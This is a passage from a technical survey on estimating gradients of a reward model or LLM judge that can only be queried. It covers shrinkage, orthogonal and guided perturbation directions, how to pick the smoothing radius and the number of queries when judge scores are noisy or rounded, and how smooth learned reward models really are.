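The Bernoulli version has d − 1 in place of d + 1. Gao and Sener call both methods shrinkage. An estimate that is always zero needs no queries and has an MSE of exactly ‖g‖², or 1.000 in the table's units. Shrinkage reduces the MSE from 10.01 to 0.909 mostly by moving the estimate towards zero.

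To see what shrinkage does, write u = σv, where v is a standard Gaussian direction. Then

[r(x + μu) − r(x)] u/μ = σ² · [r(x + μσv) − r(x)] v/(μσ).

The right-hand side is the ordinary estimator with radius μσ, multiplied by σ². With d = 1000 and K = 100, the radius is 0.30μ and the multiplier is 0.091. For a linear reward the radius has no effect, so shrinkage changes the length of the estimate but not its angle to the gradient.

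An optimiser multiplies every estimate by a step size, which can also do the shrinking. The average squared length of the ordinary estimate is (1 + (d + 1)/K)‖g‖². With this value, the previous section's calculation gives a best step size of K/(L(K + d + 1)), which is 1/L times the shrinkage factor. An ordinary estimator with a well-tuned step size therefore makes the same moves as a shrunken one with a step size of 1/L. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, reach the same conclusion from convergence theory. They show that shorter perturbations reduce the MSE, but the convergence bound gains a compensating factor, and the order of the number of steps doesn't change.

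The theorem that led Gao and Sener to minimise the MSE also requires the bias to be less than half the gradient's length. Shrinkage has a bias of (d + 1)/(K + d + 1) times the gradient's length, which meets this condition only when K exceeds d + 1. At K = 100 and d = 1000, the bias is 0.91 times the gradient's length. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when K is much smaller than d, which is when shrinkage lowers the MSE most.

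The experiments fit this account. In the regression, both shrinkage versions always had a much smaller MSE than the ordinary estimator, but they ended with a lower test loss in only five of nine settings. In eight of the nine, the grid search selected a step size for Gaussian shrinkage that was 10 or 100 times larger than the ordinary estimator's, which undoes much of the shrinking. The grid had only three step sizes, each ten times the previous one, so it may not have included a good one for either method.

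In the control tasks, shrinkage usually beat plain Bernoulli smoothing at walking and running, especially with few directions per step. When a robot arm had to reach for a target, orthogonal directions did best, followed by Bernoulli smoothing. For hopping and pushing an object, the ordinary Gaussian estimator appeared to beat everything else with K = 2 and K = 20. Gao and Sener suspect that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation and tuning the step size had already corrected the length of the estimate. The ordinary Gaussian and Bernoulli estimators also beat shrinkage on all three noisy test functions for which Gao and Sener report results.

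Shrinking the gradient estimate is a reasonable default for a queried reward model when tuning the step size is impractical. The shrunken estimate shouldn't count as a better measurement of the gradient, though, and two estimators can be compared by MSE only when each has its best scaling.

### Directions of fixed length and orthogonal directions

A direction drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d has the same variance as a Bernoulli direction, and the resulting estimates still average exactly to the gradient of a smoothed reward. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) states the known result that this smoothing is over the solid ball inside the sphere. The bias is at most μL√d, as in the Gaussian case. Drawing from the sphere takes one extra step, rescaling a Gaussian vector to length √d. In high dimensions this barely changes the vector, so spherical and Gaussian directions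 are nearly the same.

Ma and Huang looked for the distribution of u that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate when the coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The minimisers include every distribution in which u always has length √d. This covers the sphere, Bernoulli directions and a single coordinate picked at random and moved by √d, but not the Gaussian. A fixed length is best if we choose the distribution without knowing the gradient g, because the expected squared length of the estimate, averaged over all orientations of g, is E[‖u‖⁴]‖g‖²/d. This is smallest when ‖u‖² always equals its mean, d.

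Their theorem is stronger because it gives d‖g‖² as the minimum for any fixed gradient, even if the distribution depends on that gradient. In that form it is false for d above 2. Suppose g points along the first axis. Half the time, let u be √2 or −√2 along that axis and zero elsewhere. The rest of the time, let the first coordinate be zero and every other coordinate √2 or −√2 at random. Every coordinate has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated, but the estimate is 2g half the time and zero otherwise. Its average squared length is 2‖g‖², not d‖g‖². Knowing the gradient's direction can therefore remove the factor of d, which no choice of kurtosis can do.

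Directions can also depend on each other. Independent directions overlap a little, so later queries partly repeat earlier ones. If K directions of length √d are at right angles to each other and otherwise random, the estimate is d/K times the projection of g onto the space they span. Its MSE is

(d/K − 1)‖g‖² = (d − K)‖g‖²/K,

compared with (d − 1)‖g‖²/K for independent directions on the sphere. At d = 1000 and K = 100 this lowers the MSE from 9.99 to 9.00. Unlike shrinkage, this improves the direction of the estimate. At K = d the error vanishes for a linear reward, because the method has become coordinate-wise differencing along rotated axes. With 16,384 coordinates and 100 directions, however, the saving is only 0.6%.

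Gao and Sener's orthogonal baseline took about three to five times as long as the Gaussian one to draw directions, but this was still under a millisecond per step, far less than one query to a large reward model. On the noisy test functions with K = d, where orthogonality should help most, the orthogonal baseline did worse than Gaussian and Bernoulli directions. This may be partly because orthogonal directions don't remove noise in the scores.

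### Guiding the perturbations

Knowing the gradient can help so much that several methods try to estimate it. Ma and Huang use half of their queries to compute a rough estimate ĝ, then adjust the remaining directions so that (ĝ·u)² always equals ‖ĝ‖². If ĝ were exact, every estimate would have the correct component along the gradient and all the error would be perpendicular to it, but the total variance would still be (d − 1)‖g‖². In tests with 16 coordinates, this method beat Gaussian and spherical directions when given the true gradient. With an estimated gradient, it beat them on a quadratic function only when it used more than 32 directions, twice the dimension. The error measure counted only coordinates with a gradient above a small threshold, which suits a method that concentrates on large components.

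Guided ES (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) draws Gaussian directions with larger variance inside a chosen subspace. In Gao and Sener's version, up to 50 recent gradient estimates span the subspace. Half of the total variance is confined to it, and the other half is spread over all coordinates. With d = 1000 and a 50-dimensional subspace, the average estimate magnifies the part of the gradient inside the subspace 21 times more than the part outside. If the subspace holds a tenth of the gradient's squared length, twice what a random subspace would hold, the average estimate points 63 degrees away from the gradient, and more queries don't reduce that angle. The average estimate still points uphill, but progress outside the subspace is slow.

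A guess can reduce the variance without tilting the estimate. Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, subtract the guess before estimating and add it back afterwards. For a guess v the estimate is

v + [r(x + μu) − r(x) − μ(v·u)] u/μ.

The average of (v·u)u is v, so the two added terms cancel on average and the estimator's mean is ∇r_μ(x) for any v chosen before u. For a linear reward, the random part depends only on g − v, and the variance is (d + 1)‖g − v‖². A guess that accounts for 90% of the gradient's squared length cuts the variance to a tenth. A bad guess can increase the variance, so the method uses an outside hint only for the direction of v and measures the slope along it with queries. Up to a small finite-difference error, v is then the projection of g onto that direction, so g − v is never longer than g.

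Their first test was a fluid simulation with 8,192 coordinates, in which each method had 16 queries per step. The hint was the gradient of a simulation that ran for a quarter of the time. All the methods that used it made similar progress early on. As the hint lost accuracy, Guided ES levelled off, while the new method kept improving and reached the lowest final error. In a second test, on the shapes of three molecules with about 100 coordinates each, the hint stayed accurate. Guided ES beat unguided search, and the new method beat Guided ES but did about as well as following the hint alone. Adding past gradients of the shorter simulation to the hint didn't help and sometimes made results worse, because each extra direction uses a query.

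The obvious hint for a queried reward model is the gradient of an open one trained on similar preferences. The two gradients may not agree, since preference training doesn't constrain them directly. Ryabchenko and colleagues' estimator suits this situation because a useless hint wastes a few queries but doesn't change what the estimate converges to.

### Perturbing within a subspace

One can also perturb only inside a subspace instead of just favouring it. Let P be a matrix with s perpendicular columns of length 1, and set u = Pw, where w has s Gaussian coordinates. As *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (2026) explains, the estimate then converges to PPᵀg, the projection of the gradient onto the subspace. Its variance for one direction is (s + 1)‖Pᵀg‖², with s in place of d. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that deep learning has underused zeroth-order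 methods, notes that any part of the gradient outside the subspace is lost.

Restricting the perturbations to a random s-dimensional subspace offers no real advantage. On average the subspace contains only s/d of the gradient's squared length, so the estimate varies less but is also too short. If we draw a new subspace for each direction, multiplying the estimate by d/s corrects the mean, but the average squared length becomes d(s + 2)‖g‖²/s. For d = 1000 and s = 10 this is 1,200‖g‖², slightly worse than the 1,002‖g‖² of ordinary Gaussian directions. Drawing 100 directions from a single random ten-dimensional subspace is far worse, because ten well-chosen queries and one at x would already have measured the slope in every direction within it.

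Park and colleagues reach a similar view by studying curvature. They compare random low-rank subspaces, random subsets of coordinates and random blocks of coordinates, and prove that all three have the same expected overlap with the directions in which the function curves. Average convergence should therefore be similar, so they recommend whichever is fastest to compute. However, the overlap varies more for blocks, so a method that learns which blocks are good could gain from picking them.

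Restricting perturbations to a subspace helps when that subspace contains much more of the gradient than a random one of the same dimension would. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* argues that gradients have this structure during the training of large models, and reports faster convergence than with full-space perturbation. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) learns the subspace during the run. Its relative variance was much lower than with random subspaces, which had lower relative variance than full-space perturbation. But the paper defines relative variance as the variance of the estimate's length divided by ‖g‖², so any estimator can reduce it by shrinking its output, and one that always returned zero would have a relative variance of zero. The angle between the estimate and the true gradient is a fairer measure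 because rescaling doesn't affect it. These results also concern the weights of language models, and the gradient of a reward with respect to latent noise or an image may not have the same low-dimensional structure.

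## Setting the smoothing radius and the number of queries

With exact scores, a smaller radius μ reduces the smoothing bias with no drawback. But real scoring services add noise or round their scores, and the estimator divides these errors by μ. The radius therefore has to be large enough for the reward to change by more than these errors between two queries, but small enough for the reward's slope to stay roughly constant over that distance.

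### How much a judge varies between identical calls

A reward model with a linear layer on top gives the same output the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, but a language-model judge that samples a written verdict can score it differently on each call. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score 58 answers 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. For a given answer, the standard deviation between calls was about 0.60, or 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores. The share is high partly because all the answers were good, but gradient estimation is harder still because it compares outputs that are almost identical.

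*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its steadiest judge on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Factual tasks can give much steadier scores. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on factual questions with lists as answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score in all five runs for 86% to 90% of the answers. These judges are weaker than the best current models, and the figures vary widely between tasks, so users should measure the noise of their own service.

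Setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the judge always picks its most likely next word, makes scores more repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used this setting and still found that scoring the same outputs again changed their ranking. A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings.

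### Noise against smoothing bias

Suppose that each score carries an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For one direction, the antithetic estimator then contains the extra term

(e₊ − e₋) u / (2μ),

where e₊ and e₋ are the errors of the two scores. The difference e₊ − e₋ has variance 2s², and ‖u‖² averages d. The average squared length of the extra term is therefore 2s²d/(4μ²), and averaging over K directions gives

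noise error = d s² / (2Kμ²).

With d = 100, K = 100 and s = 0.1, the noise error is 0.5 at μ = 0.1 and 50 at μ = 0.01. If the gradient has length 1, the random directions contribute a variance of 1.01, so the noise adds about half as much again at the larger radius and about 50 times as much at the smaller one. For d = 1000 and exact scores, Nesterov's formula gave a radius of 0.0001. With noisy scores, that radius would be unusable because the noise error would be 5,000,000.

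The forward-difference estimator has four times the noise error of the central-difference estimator for the same K and μ, because it divides by μ instead of 2μ. But it needs about half as many queries, so its noise error is only twice as large for the same number of queries. All K directions share the value at x, so averaging many calls there removes this disadvantage.

The smoothing bias sets an upper limit on the radius. Squaring the direct bound on the bias, μL√d, gives μ²L²d. The table shows the sum of the errors for L = 1.

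| Radius μ | Noise error | Squared bias, at most | Variance from directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 51.02 |
| 0.03 | 5.56 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 6.66 |
| 0.084 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 9.00 | 1.01 | 10.07 |

The total leaves out the effect of curvature on the variance, which the antithetic form cancels for a quadratic reward. The smallest total occurs where the noise error equals the squared bias:

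μ = √( s / (L√(2K)) ).

The best radius does not depend on the dimension d, because both errors are proportional to d. Quadrupling the noise doubles the best radius, and using 16 times as many directions halves it.

This radius is conservative because it is chosen for the worst-case reward with smoothness constant L. If the second derivatives also change at a rate of at most M, the bias is at most μ²Md/2 and the best radius becomes (s²/(KM²d))^(1/6). With M = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, this radius is exactly 0.1 and the squared bias is at most 0.25. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, prove bounds with the same dependence on noise and radius, though their constant for the noise is six times larger. They also allow the noise to vary from one queried point to another, as a judge's does.

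### Rounded and clipped scores

Suppose a reward has a gradient of length 1 and a service rounds its scores to the nearest 0.1. At μ = 0.01, the two true scores in a pair typically differ by less than 0.02. They round to different numbers only if a rounding boundary lies between them. If r(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, 84% of pairs get the same rounded score and contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. The remaining pairs differ by 0.1, which implies a slope of 5 when the true slope is usually below 1.

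These errors don't cancel, because r(x) stays fixed while we estimate one gradient. For a linear reward, the average estimate still points in the right direction, but rounding changes its length by a factor that depends on where r(x) lies relative to the rounding boundaries. The factor is smallest when r(x) is halfway between two boundaries and largest when it is on a boundary.

| Radius μ | Pairs with equal scores | Length of average estimate (true length 1) |
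|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.00003 to 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 55% | 0.66 to 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 0.99 to 1.01 |

Rounding thus becomes nearly harmless once the standard deviation of the true scores across the cloud, μ‖g‖, reaches half a rounding step. At that radius it adds only about a sixth to the variance from the directions. A similar limit applies to noise, which contributes no more variance than the directions do if μ‖g‖ is at least s/√2. For a rounding step w, the smallest useful radius is therefore

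μ_min = max(w/2, s/√2) / ‖g‖.

For Yagubyan's judges, with whole-number scores and s = 0.6, the nudges would have to change the underlying score by about half a point. Most small changes to an answer are unlikely to do that.

The actual rounding step can be larger than the scale's smallest interval. Kim's judge could return any score from 0 to 100, but it gave equal scores to 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs of different outputs. The outputs were tables transcribed from images, so Kim could measure their accuracy against the correct tables. The judge still gave equal scores to 23.6% to 42.2% of the pairs whose accuracy differed by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

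Some noise in the judge's scores can be useful. If a judge returns 7 on some calls and 8 on others, averaging many calls can detect a difference smaller than one point, while a judge at temperature 0 may return 7 every time. If the service provides the probability of each possible score, weighting the scores by their probabilities gives a continuous reward from a single call. When the judge writes a critique first, these probabilities depend on the critique, so some noise remains.

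Worst-case theory gives much weaker guarantees under rounding. Gasnikov, Lobanov and Stonyakin (2023), in *Highly Smooth Zeroth-Order Methods for Solving Optimization Problems under the PL Condition*, allow any error up to a fixed size, including errors chosen to mislead the optimiser. For functions on which every flat point is a global optimum, they quote a final error of order d² times that size for Gaussian smoothing. With d = 100 and errors up to 0.05, this is of order 500, which guarantees nothing for a score between 0 and 10. Rounding errors change sign repeatedly across a wide enough cloud, so they cancel, which the theory doesn't assume.

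If the service clips scores at 10, the reward looks flat in the part of the cloud above that limit. For a linear reward, the average estimate is the true gradient multiplied by the fraction of the cloud below the limit. This fraction is one half when r(x) is exactly at the limit, and it falls towards zero as r(x) rises further above it. Yagubyan's answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the problem can easily arise with good outputs. A stricter scoring rubric helps more than changing the radius.

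### Sharing randomness between paired queries

Noise does little harm if both scores in a pair contain the same error, because the difference cancels it. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ) and the noise error becomes

d s²(1 − ρ) / (2Kμ²).

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the noise error to a tenth, as much as ten times the number of directions would.

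The easiest randomness to share is the choice of prompt. When a reward is an average over many prompts, both queries in a pair should use the same one. If the score for each prompt changes smoothly with x, the correlation between the two scores approaches 1 as μ shrinks, and the noise in the gradient estimate stays bounded. The remaining noise comes from differences between the gradients for different prompts.

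Fixing the random seed of a language-model judge is less reliable. A small change in the output being judged can alter an early word of the critique, and the two verdicts may then have little in common. Zhang and colleagues note a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning, where sharing randomness would require exposing a system to exactly the same disturbances twice.

Drawing a new random sample for every query can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, study convex functions whose values depend on a random sample. To come within ε of the optimum in the worst case, even the best method needs on the order of d/ε² pairs of queries if both queries in a pair share the sample, and at least on the order of d²/ε² queries if each one draws a new sample. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions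 equal 10,000 and 1,000,000. The gap largely disappears for linear functions, where a large radius causes no bias and can make the noise negligible.

### More directions, more steps or repeated calls

For a linear reward, write ν = s²/(2μ²‖g‖²) for the noise variance relative to the signal in one slope. The directions and the noise together give an MSE of about

d(1 + ν)‖g‖² / K.

The number of directions K must therefore grow in proportion to d to keep the accuracy constant. If θ is the typical angle between the estimate and the gradient, K is about d(1 + ν)/tan²θ. With d = 100 and ν = 0.5, an angle of 45 degrees takes 150 directions and an angle of 30 degrees takes 450. For latent noise with 16,384 coordinates and the same ν, an angle of 45 degrees would take about 25,000.

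No estimator can avoid this growth in general. Alabdulkareem and Honorio (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, prove that with T noisy scores the total absolute error over all coordinates is at least of order √(d/T) in the worst case. Halving this bound takes four times as many queries. Their proof assumes that the reward is at most twice as large as the noise bound, which prevents a method from making the noise negligible by taking very large steps.

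An optimiser can also spend its queries on more steps. With the best step size, the earlier calculation for a reward with smoothness constant L guarantees an average gain per step of about

‖g‖²K / (2L(K + 1 + d(1 + ν))).

Dividing the gain by K gives the gain per direction, which changes little until K approaches d(1 + ν). For exact scores and d = 1000, using 100 directions per step instead of one lowers the gain per direction by 9%, and using 1,000 halves it. Duchi and colleagues' bounds show the same pattern. With m queries per step that share one random sample, the best possible error after k steps is of order √(d/(mk)), so only the total number of queries, mk, matters until m reaches about d.

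The choice of K therefore depends mostly on whether queries can run in parallel. If the service answers one query at a time, a small K with a small step size makes the most progress for a given number of queries. If it can answer 100 pairs at once, K = 100 makes 91 times as much progress per step as K = 1 when d = 1000, and needs only about 10% more queries in total.

Using queries on new directions is usually better than repeating calls at the same points, because repeated calls reduce the noise but not the variance from the directions, whereas new directions reduce both. In the example with d = 100 and μ = 0.1, using 200 queries for 100 directions with one call at each point gives a variance of 1.51, compared with 4.54 for 25 directions with four calls at each point. Hikima and Takeda recommend new directions for the same reason.

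Hikima and Takeda's analysis also reverses Berahas and colleagues' conclusion, reached for bounded errors, that coordinate-wise differences measure a gradient better than random directions. For a given query distance t and total number of queries, independent noise causes the same error in both methods. But the bias is guaranteed to be at most Lt√d/2 for coordinate-wise differences and at most Lt for random directions. Random directions can therefore use a query distance √d/2 times as large for the same guaranteed bias, which divides the noise error by d/4. To reach a point with a gradient of length ε, Hikima and Takeda's bounds require on the order of d²/ε⁶ queries with Gaussian or spherical directions and d³/ε⁶ with coordinate-wise ones. They prove only d³/ε⁶ for Bernoulli directions, whose guaranteed bias is also larger.

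### Reusing past queries

Old scores remain informative as long as x has not moved far. Zhang and colleagues' estimator, which subtracts the previous step's score, compared badly with true pairs when scores were exact. But when scores are noisy, its guarantees are of the same order as those for pairs with independent noise, so it is a better option for services that don't allow shared randomness.

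A running average of past estimates uses more of the history. If the gradient stays the same, giving each new estimate weight 0.1 and the old average weight 0.9 reduces the variance to 1/19 of a single estimate's. When x moves, the average lags behind by about nine steps, which adds a bias of up to L times the distance x moves in those steps. The benefit for optimisation is smaller than a factor of 19, because an optimiser with small steps already averages its errors over time. Past estimates can also serve as the guess in Ryabchenko and colleagues' correction, which reduces the variance from the directions but not the noise in the scores.

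Once the recent pairs outnumber the coordinates, least squares makes better use of them. Each pair gives a noisy measurement of g·u, and the method finds the vector g that best fits all of these measurements. With K pairs, Gaussian directions and a linear reward, its MSE is

d s² / (2μ²(K − d − 1)).

The fit removes the variance that comes from the random choice of directions. For d = 100, K = 400 and s = μ = 0.1, its error is 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the usual average. When K is close to d, the fit is unstable and the average is safer.

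Past scores can also help set the step size. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* proposes dividing each step by a single running measure of recent slopes for the whole model. In language-model fine-tuning, this matched a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps a separate measure for every weight. The separate measures contain little information when K is much smaller than d, because the average square of each entry in an estimate is then close to ‖g‖²/K.

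### Choosing μ and K from a pilot run

The formulas for the best radius depend on L or M, which are rarely known for a reward model that can only be queried. A pilot run can provide measurements to use instead.

1. Score the same output 30 times and compute the standard deviation s, which 30 calls determine to within about 13%. Look at the scores of a range of outputs to find the actual rounding step w and to see whether they crowd against a limit.
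2. Draw 100 Gaussian directions. Query both sides of x at radii of, for example, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with the same directions at each radius. For each pair, record the slope D = (a − b)/(2μ), where a and b are the two scores.
3. Estimate ‖g‖² at each radius as the average of D² minus s²/(2μ²). The squared length of the gradient estimate is not a substitute, because even without noise it is too large by a factor of 1 + (d + 1)/K. Rule out radii below μ_min.
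4. Compare the slopes along the same directions at neighbouring radii. Average the squared differences, subtract s²/(2μ²) for each of the two radii, and take the square root. Choose the largest radius at which this change is still below about a third of ‖g‖.
5. Compute ν at that radius. For a single gradient measurement, set K to d(1 + ν)/tan²θ for the desired angle θ. For optimisation, set K to the number of pairs that the service can answer at once, but no higher than about d(1 + ν).

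In step 4, the measured change in slope limits how far apart the two smoothed gradients can be, with no factor of d. Let δ be the difference between the slopes at the two radii. The smoothed gradients differ by the average of δu, whose component along any unit vector v is the average of δ(v·u). Since (v·u)² averages 1, this component, and therefore the distance between the gradients, can't exceed the root-mean-square value of δ.

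For example, the reward r(x) = sin(x₁) has a gradient of length 1 at the origin. The table gives the values that a very large pilot run would produce there with d = 100 and s = 0.1.

| Radius μ | Noise in one slope | Change from previous radius | K for 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.36 | – | 656 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.006 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 106 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 101 |

The procedure selects a radius of 0.3, where smoothing shortens the gradient by 4%. A radius of 1 would shorten it by 39% and barely reduce the number of directions needed. The cautious formula with L = 1 and K = 100 gives a radius of 0.084, because it allows for much rougher rewards than this one.

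A pilot with only 100 directions is less precise. When it compares radii of 0.1 and 0.3, noise can hide changes of up to about 0.3, so a small measured change is weak evidence that the bias is small. The comparison between radii of 0.3 and 1 is much clearer. The 100 pairs of queries at the chosen radius also provide a first gradient estimate.

The pilot needs repeating during a long run because ‖g‖ shrinks as x approaches a peak. This raises μ_min, while the upper limit set by curvature usually doesn't grow. Eventually no radius satisfies both limits, and more steps at the same K will mostly follow noise. The options then are to use many more directions per step or to stop.

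## Checking that a learned reward model meets the estimator's conditions

A pilot run can find a good radius only if the reward behaves roughly as the theory assumes. The theory assumes a fixed, smooth function, whereas a queried reward model is a trained network on a service run by someone else. The table lists the estimator's conditions, what each one provides, and how often neural reward models meet it.

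| Condition | What it provides | Neural reward models |
|---|---|---|
| The average over the cloud is finite | The estimate has the gradient of r_μ as its mean | Almost always meet it |
| r is differentiable | The gradient of r_μ approaches that of r as μ shrinks | Usually meet it inside the network, less often for the whole service |
| L is moderate | The two gradients are close at a usable radius | Unknown until someone measures it |
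| The perturbed inputs resemble the training data | The scores keep their usual meaning | Often fail it |
| The same function answers every query | Differences in score come from the perturbation | Depends on the service |

### Finite averages and missing scores

The smoothing identity requires that scores don't grow too fast with distance from x. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that growth no faster than some fixed power of the distance is enough, even for a function with jumps. ReLU networks meet this condition because they are piecewise linear, so their output grows at most in proportion to the distance. Most transformer reward models also meet it, because they rescale their last hidden state before the final linear layer, which keeps their scores within fixed limits for any input.

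Missing scores are a more likely problem. If a service rejects some of the perturbed inputs and we drop those queries, the remaining perturbations no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, and the mean of the estimate is no longer the gradient of r_μ. For example, an image service may reject pixel values outside the permitted range, so we have to clip the perturbed pixels before sending them. The estimator should still multiply each score by the direction u as we drew it. The estimate then has the correct mean for the reward of the clipped image, but it gives a pixel already at its maximum only half its slope, because half of the perturbations leave that pixel unchanged.

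### Jumps and kinks

A step shows what happens without differentiability. Let r be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. The true gradient is zero on either side of the step and doesn't exist at the step itself. The smoothed reward r_μ(x) is the fraction of the cloud that lies at or above zero, and its slope at x = 0 is

1 / (μ√(2π)) = 3.99 for μ = 0.1.

Halving μ doubles this slope, so the smoothed gradients at the step do not converge as μ shrinks. Away from the step, they approach the true gradient of zero. With μ = 0.1, the smoothed slope is 0.54 at x = 0.2 and 0.000015 at x = 0.5, where about one antithetic pair in 1.7 million has a point on the other side of the step.

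The figure of 3.99 shows an optimiser which side of the step is better, but backpropagation can't supply it. Suh and colleagues use the same step to show that averaging exact gradients over a cloud of samples gives zero, because no sample lands exactly on the jump. Each sample's gradient is zero, so the variance is also zero and doesn't reveal the error.

A steep ramp causes almost the same problem as a step. If the score rises by 1 over a width of 0.001, the slope there is 1,000, but only about one sample in 250 lands on the ramp. An average of 100 exact gradients is therefore zero about two times in three. Changing the step to a ramp hardly affects score differences, so this case is an exception to the rule that anyone who holds the weights should use backpropagation.

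It is less clear how often the exception matters. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, ask whether bias from jumps is the main obstacle in robot control. They offer a simple test for switching between exact gradients and queries in non-smooth regions. But they also got strong results on differentiable control tasks without looking for jumps, by weighting the two kinds of estimate according to their variance.

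Jumps in the reward can come from mixture-of-experts layers inside the network, where a tiny change to the input may send it to a different part of the network. They also come from steps outside the network, such as deducting a fixed number of points under a rule, converting pixels to whole numbers and rounding scores.

Kinks do much less harm than jumps. The function |x| has a slope of 1 to the right of zero. With a smoothing radius of μ = 0.1, its smoothed slope is 0.38 at x = 0.05 and 0.997 at x = 0.3, so the bias is confined to within a few radii of the kink. More generally, suppose r never changes by more than C times the distance moved. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) states the known result that smoothing such a function over a small ball gives a gradient that is an average of the function's slopes within that ball. The smoothed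 gradient of a ReLU network is therefore always an average of nearby gradients, which isn't true at a jump.

### Ripples

A function can be differentiable everywhere and still defeat the estimator at any practical radius. Take

r(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x).

In the score x + 0.05 sin(100x), the sine term never changes the score by more than 0.05, but it makes the gradient, 1 + 5 cos(100x), swing between −4 and 6. The smoothness constant L is 500. Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation μ leaves the linear term unchanged and multiplies the sine term by exp(−(100μ)²/2).

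| Radius μ | Range of the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3.98 to 5.98 |
| 0.01 | −2.03 to 4.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.32 to 1.68 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.99998 to 1.00002 |

The last row is a failure if the goal is the gradient of the model itself. At x = 0.0314 the true gradient is −4, but the estimate is +1, and using more directions only brings the estimate closer to +1. Estimating the true gradient to within 0.1 everywhere requires a radius of about 0.002. At that radius, the two scores in a pair differ by at most 0.024, which noise or rounding can easily hide.

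The smoothed gradient is probably the better choice for increasing the reward. Starting from x = 0, an optimiser that follows the true gradient in small steps gets stuck on the first ripple, at x = 0.018, with a reward of 0.067. One that follows the smoothed gradient keeps climbing, and every unit it moves raises the true r by between 0.9 and 1.1. Suh and colleagues make a similar case for smoothing in physics. In one of their examples, a ball is thrown at a pivoting bar, and the throw that transfers the most momentum is close to one that misses. The smoothed objective favours a slightly weaker throw that tolerates small errors.

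Smoothing improves the gradient's direction if the ripple is an accident of training, because removing it brings the gradient closer to what people want. But the ripple may also encode a real preference about fine detail, such as the legibility of small print in an image, and smoothing removes that as well. The two cases can't be told apart from the scores alone. *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a 2026 survey of differentiable simulation, notes that a smoothed objective is usually a different optimisation problem from the original, and that smoothing an intermediate step differs from smoothing the final result. Perturbing a generator's latent noise therefore defines a different smoothed reward from perturbing its output.

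Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, suggest treating a badly behaved function as a smooth one plus a bounded error. Here the smooth part is x, with slope 1, and the error is at most 0.05. For a single central difference with a step of 0.05, their bound on the slope error is 0.05/0.05 = 1. The actual error can nearly reach this bound, since the estimated slope ranges from 0.04 to 1.96 depending on x. Gaussian directions give much better estimates at the same radius because their steps vary in length, so the ripple cancels in the average. With only a few directions the ripple cancels less, and the first estimates in a run can be as poor as a single difference.

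### How sensitive real reward models are

Published tests suggest that reward models have something like ripples. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and answers of a standard test set. The edits, which included adding spaces around punctuation, introducing typing errors, paraphrasing the text and changing the layout of mathematical answers, should not change which answer is better. All ten reward models tested, which were among the best on that test set in late 2024, lost accuracy. Swapping the layouts of the right and wrong answers to mathematical problems cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, and some edits pushed models below chance. Raw scores also changed a lot under edits that hardly affected the rankings.

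Training can reduce the sensitivity. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between a model's scores for an answer and for its paraphrase. On ordinary conversations, the edits lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and the penalised model's by 7.9. On coding and mathematics, the penalty reduced the drop only from 20.7 to 15.8 points. It also lowered accuracy on unedited conversations from 93.6% to 90.5%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare other training methods, and also cites large drops in accuracy under minor edits as the reason for robust training.

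These results don't measure L. A typing error replaces whole tokens, which may move the input a long way in the model's input space. A model's score could therefore change a lot under typing errors and still be smooth around each point. The tests do show that scores can change a great deal while quality stays the same, so it isn't safe to assume that a reward model has a small L without measuring it.

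### Evidence from learned critics

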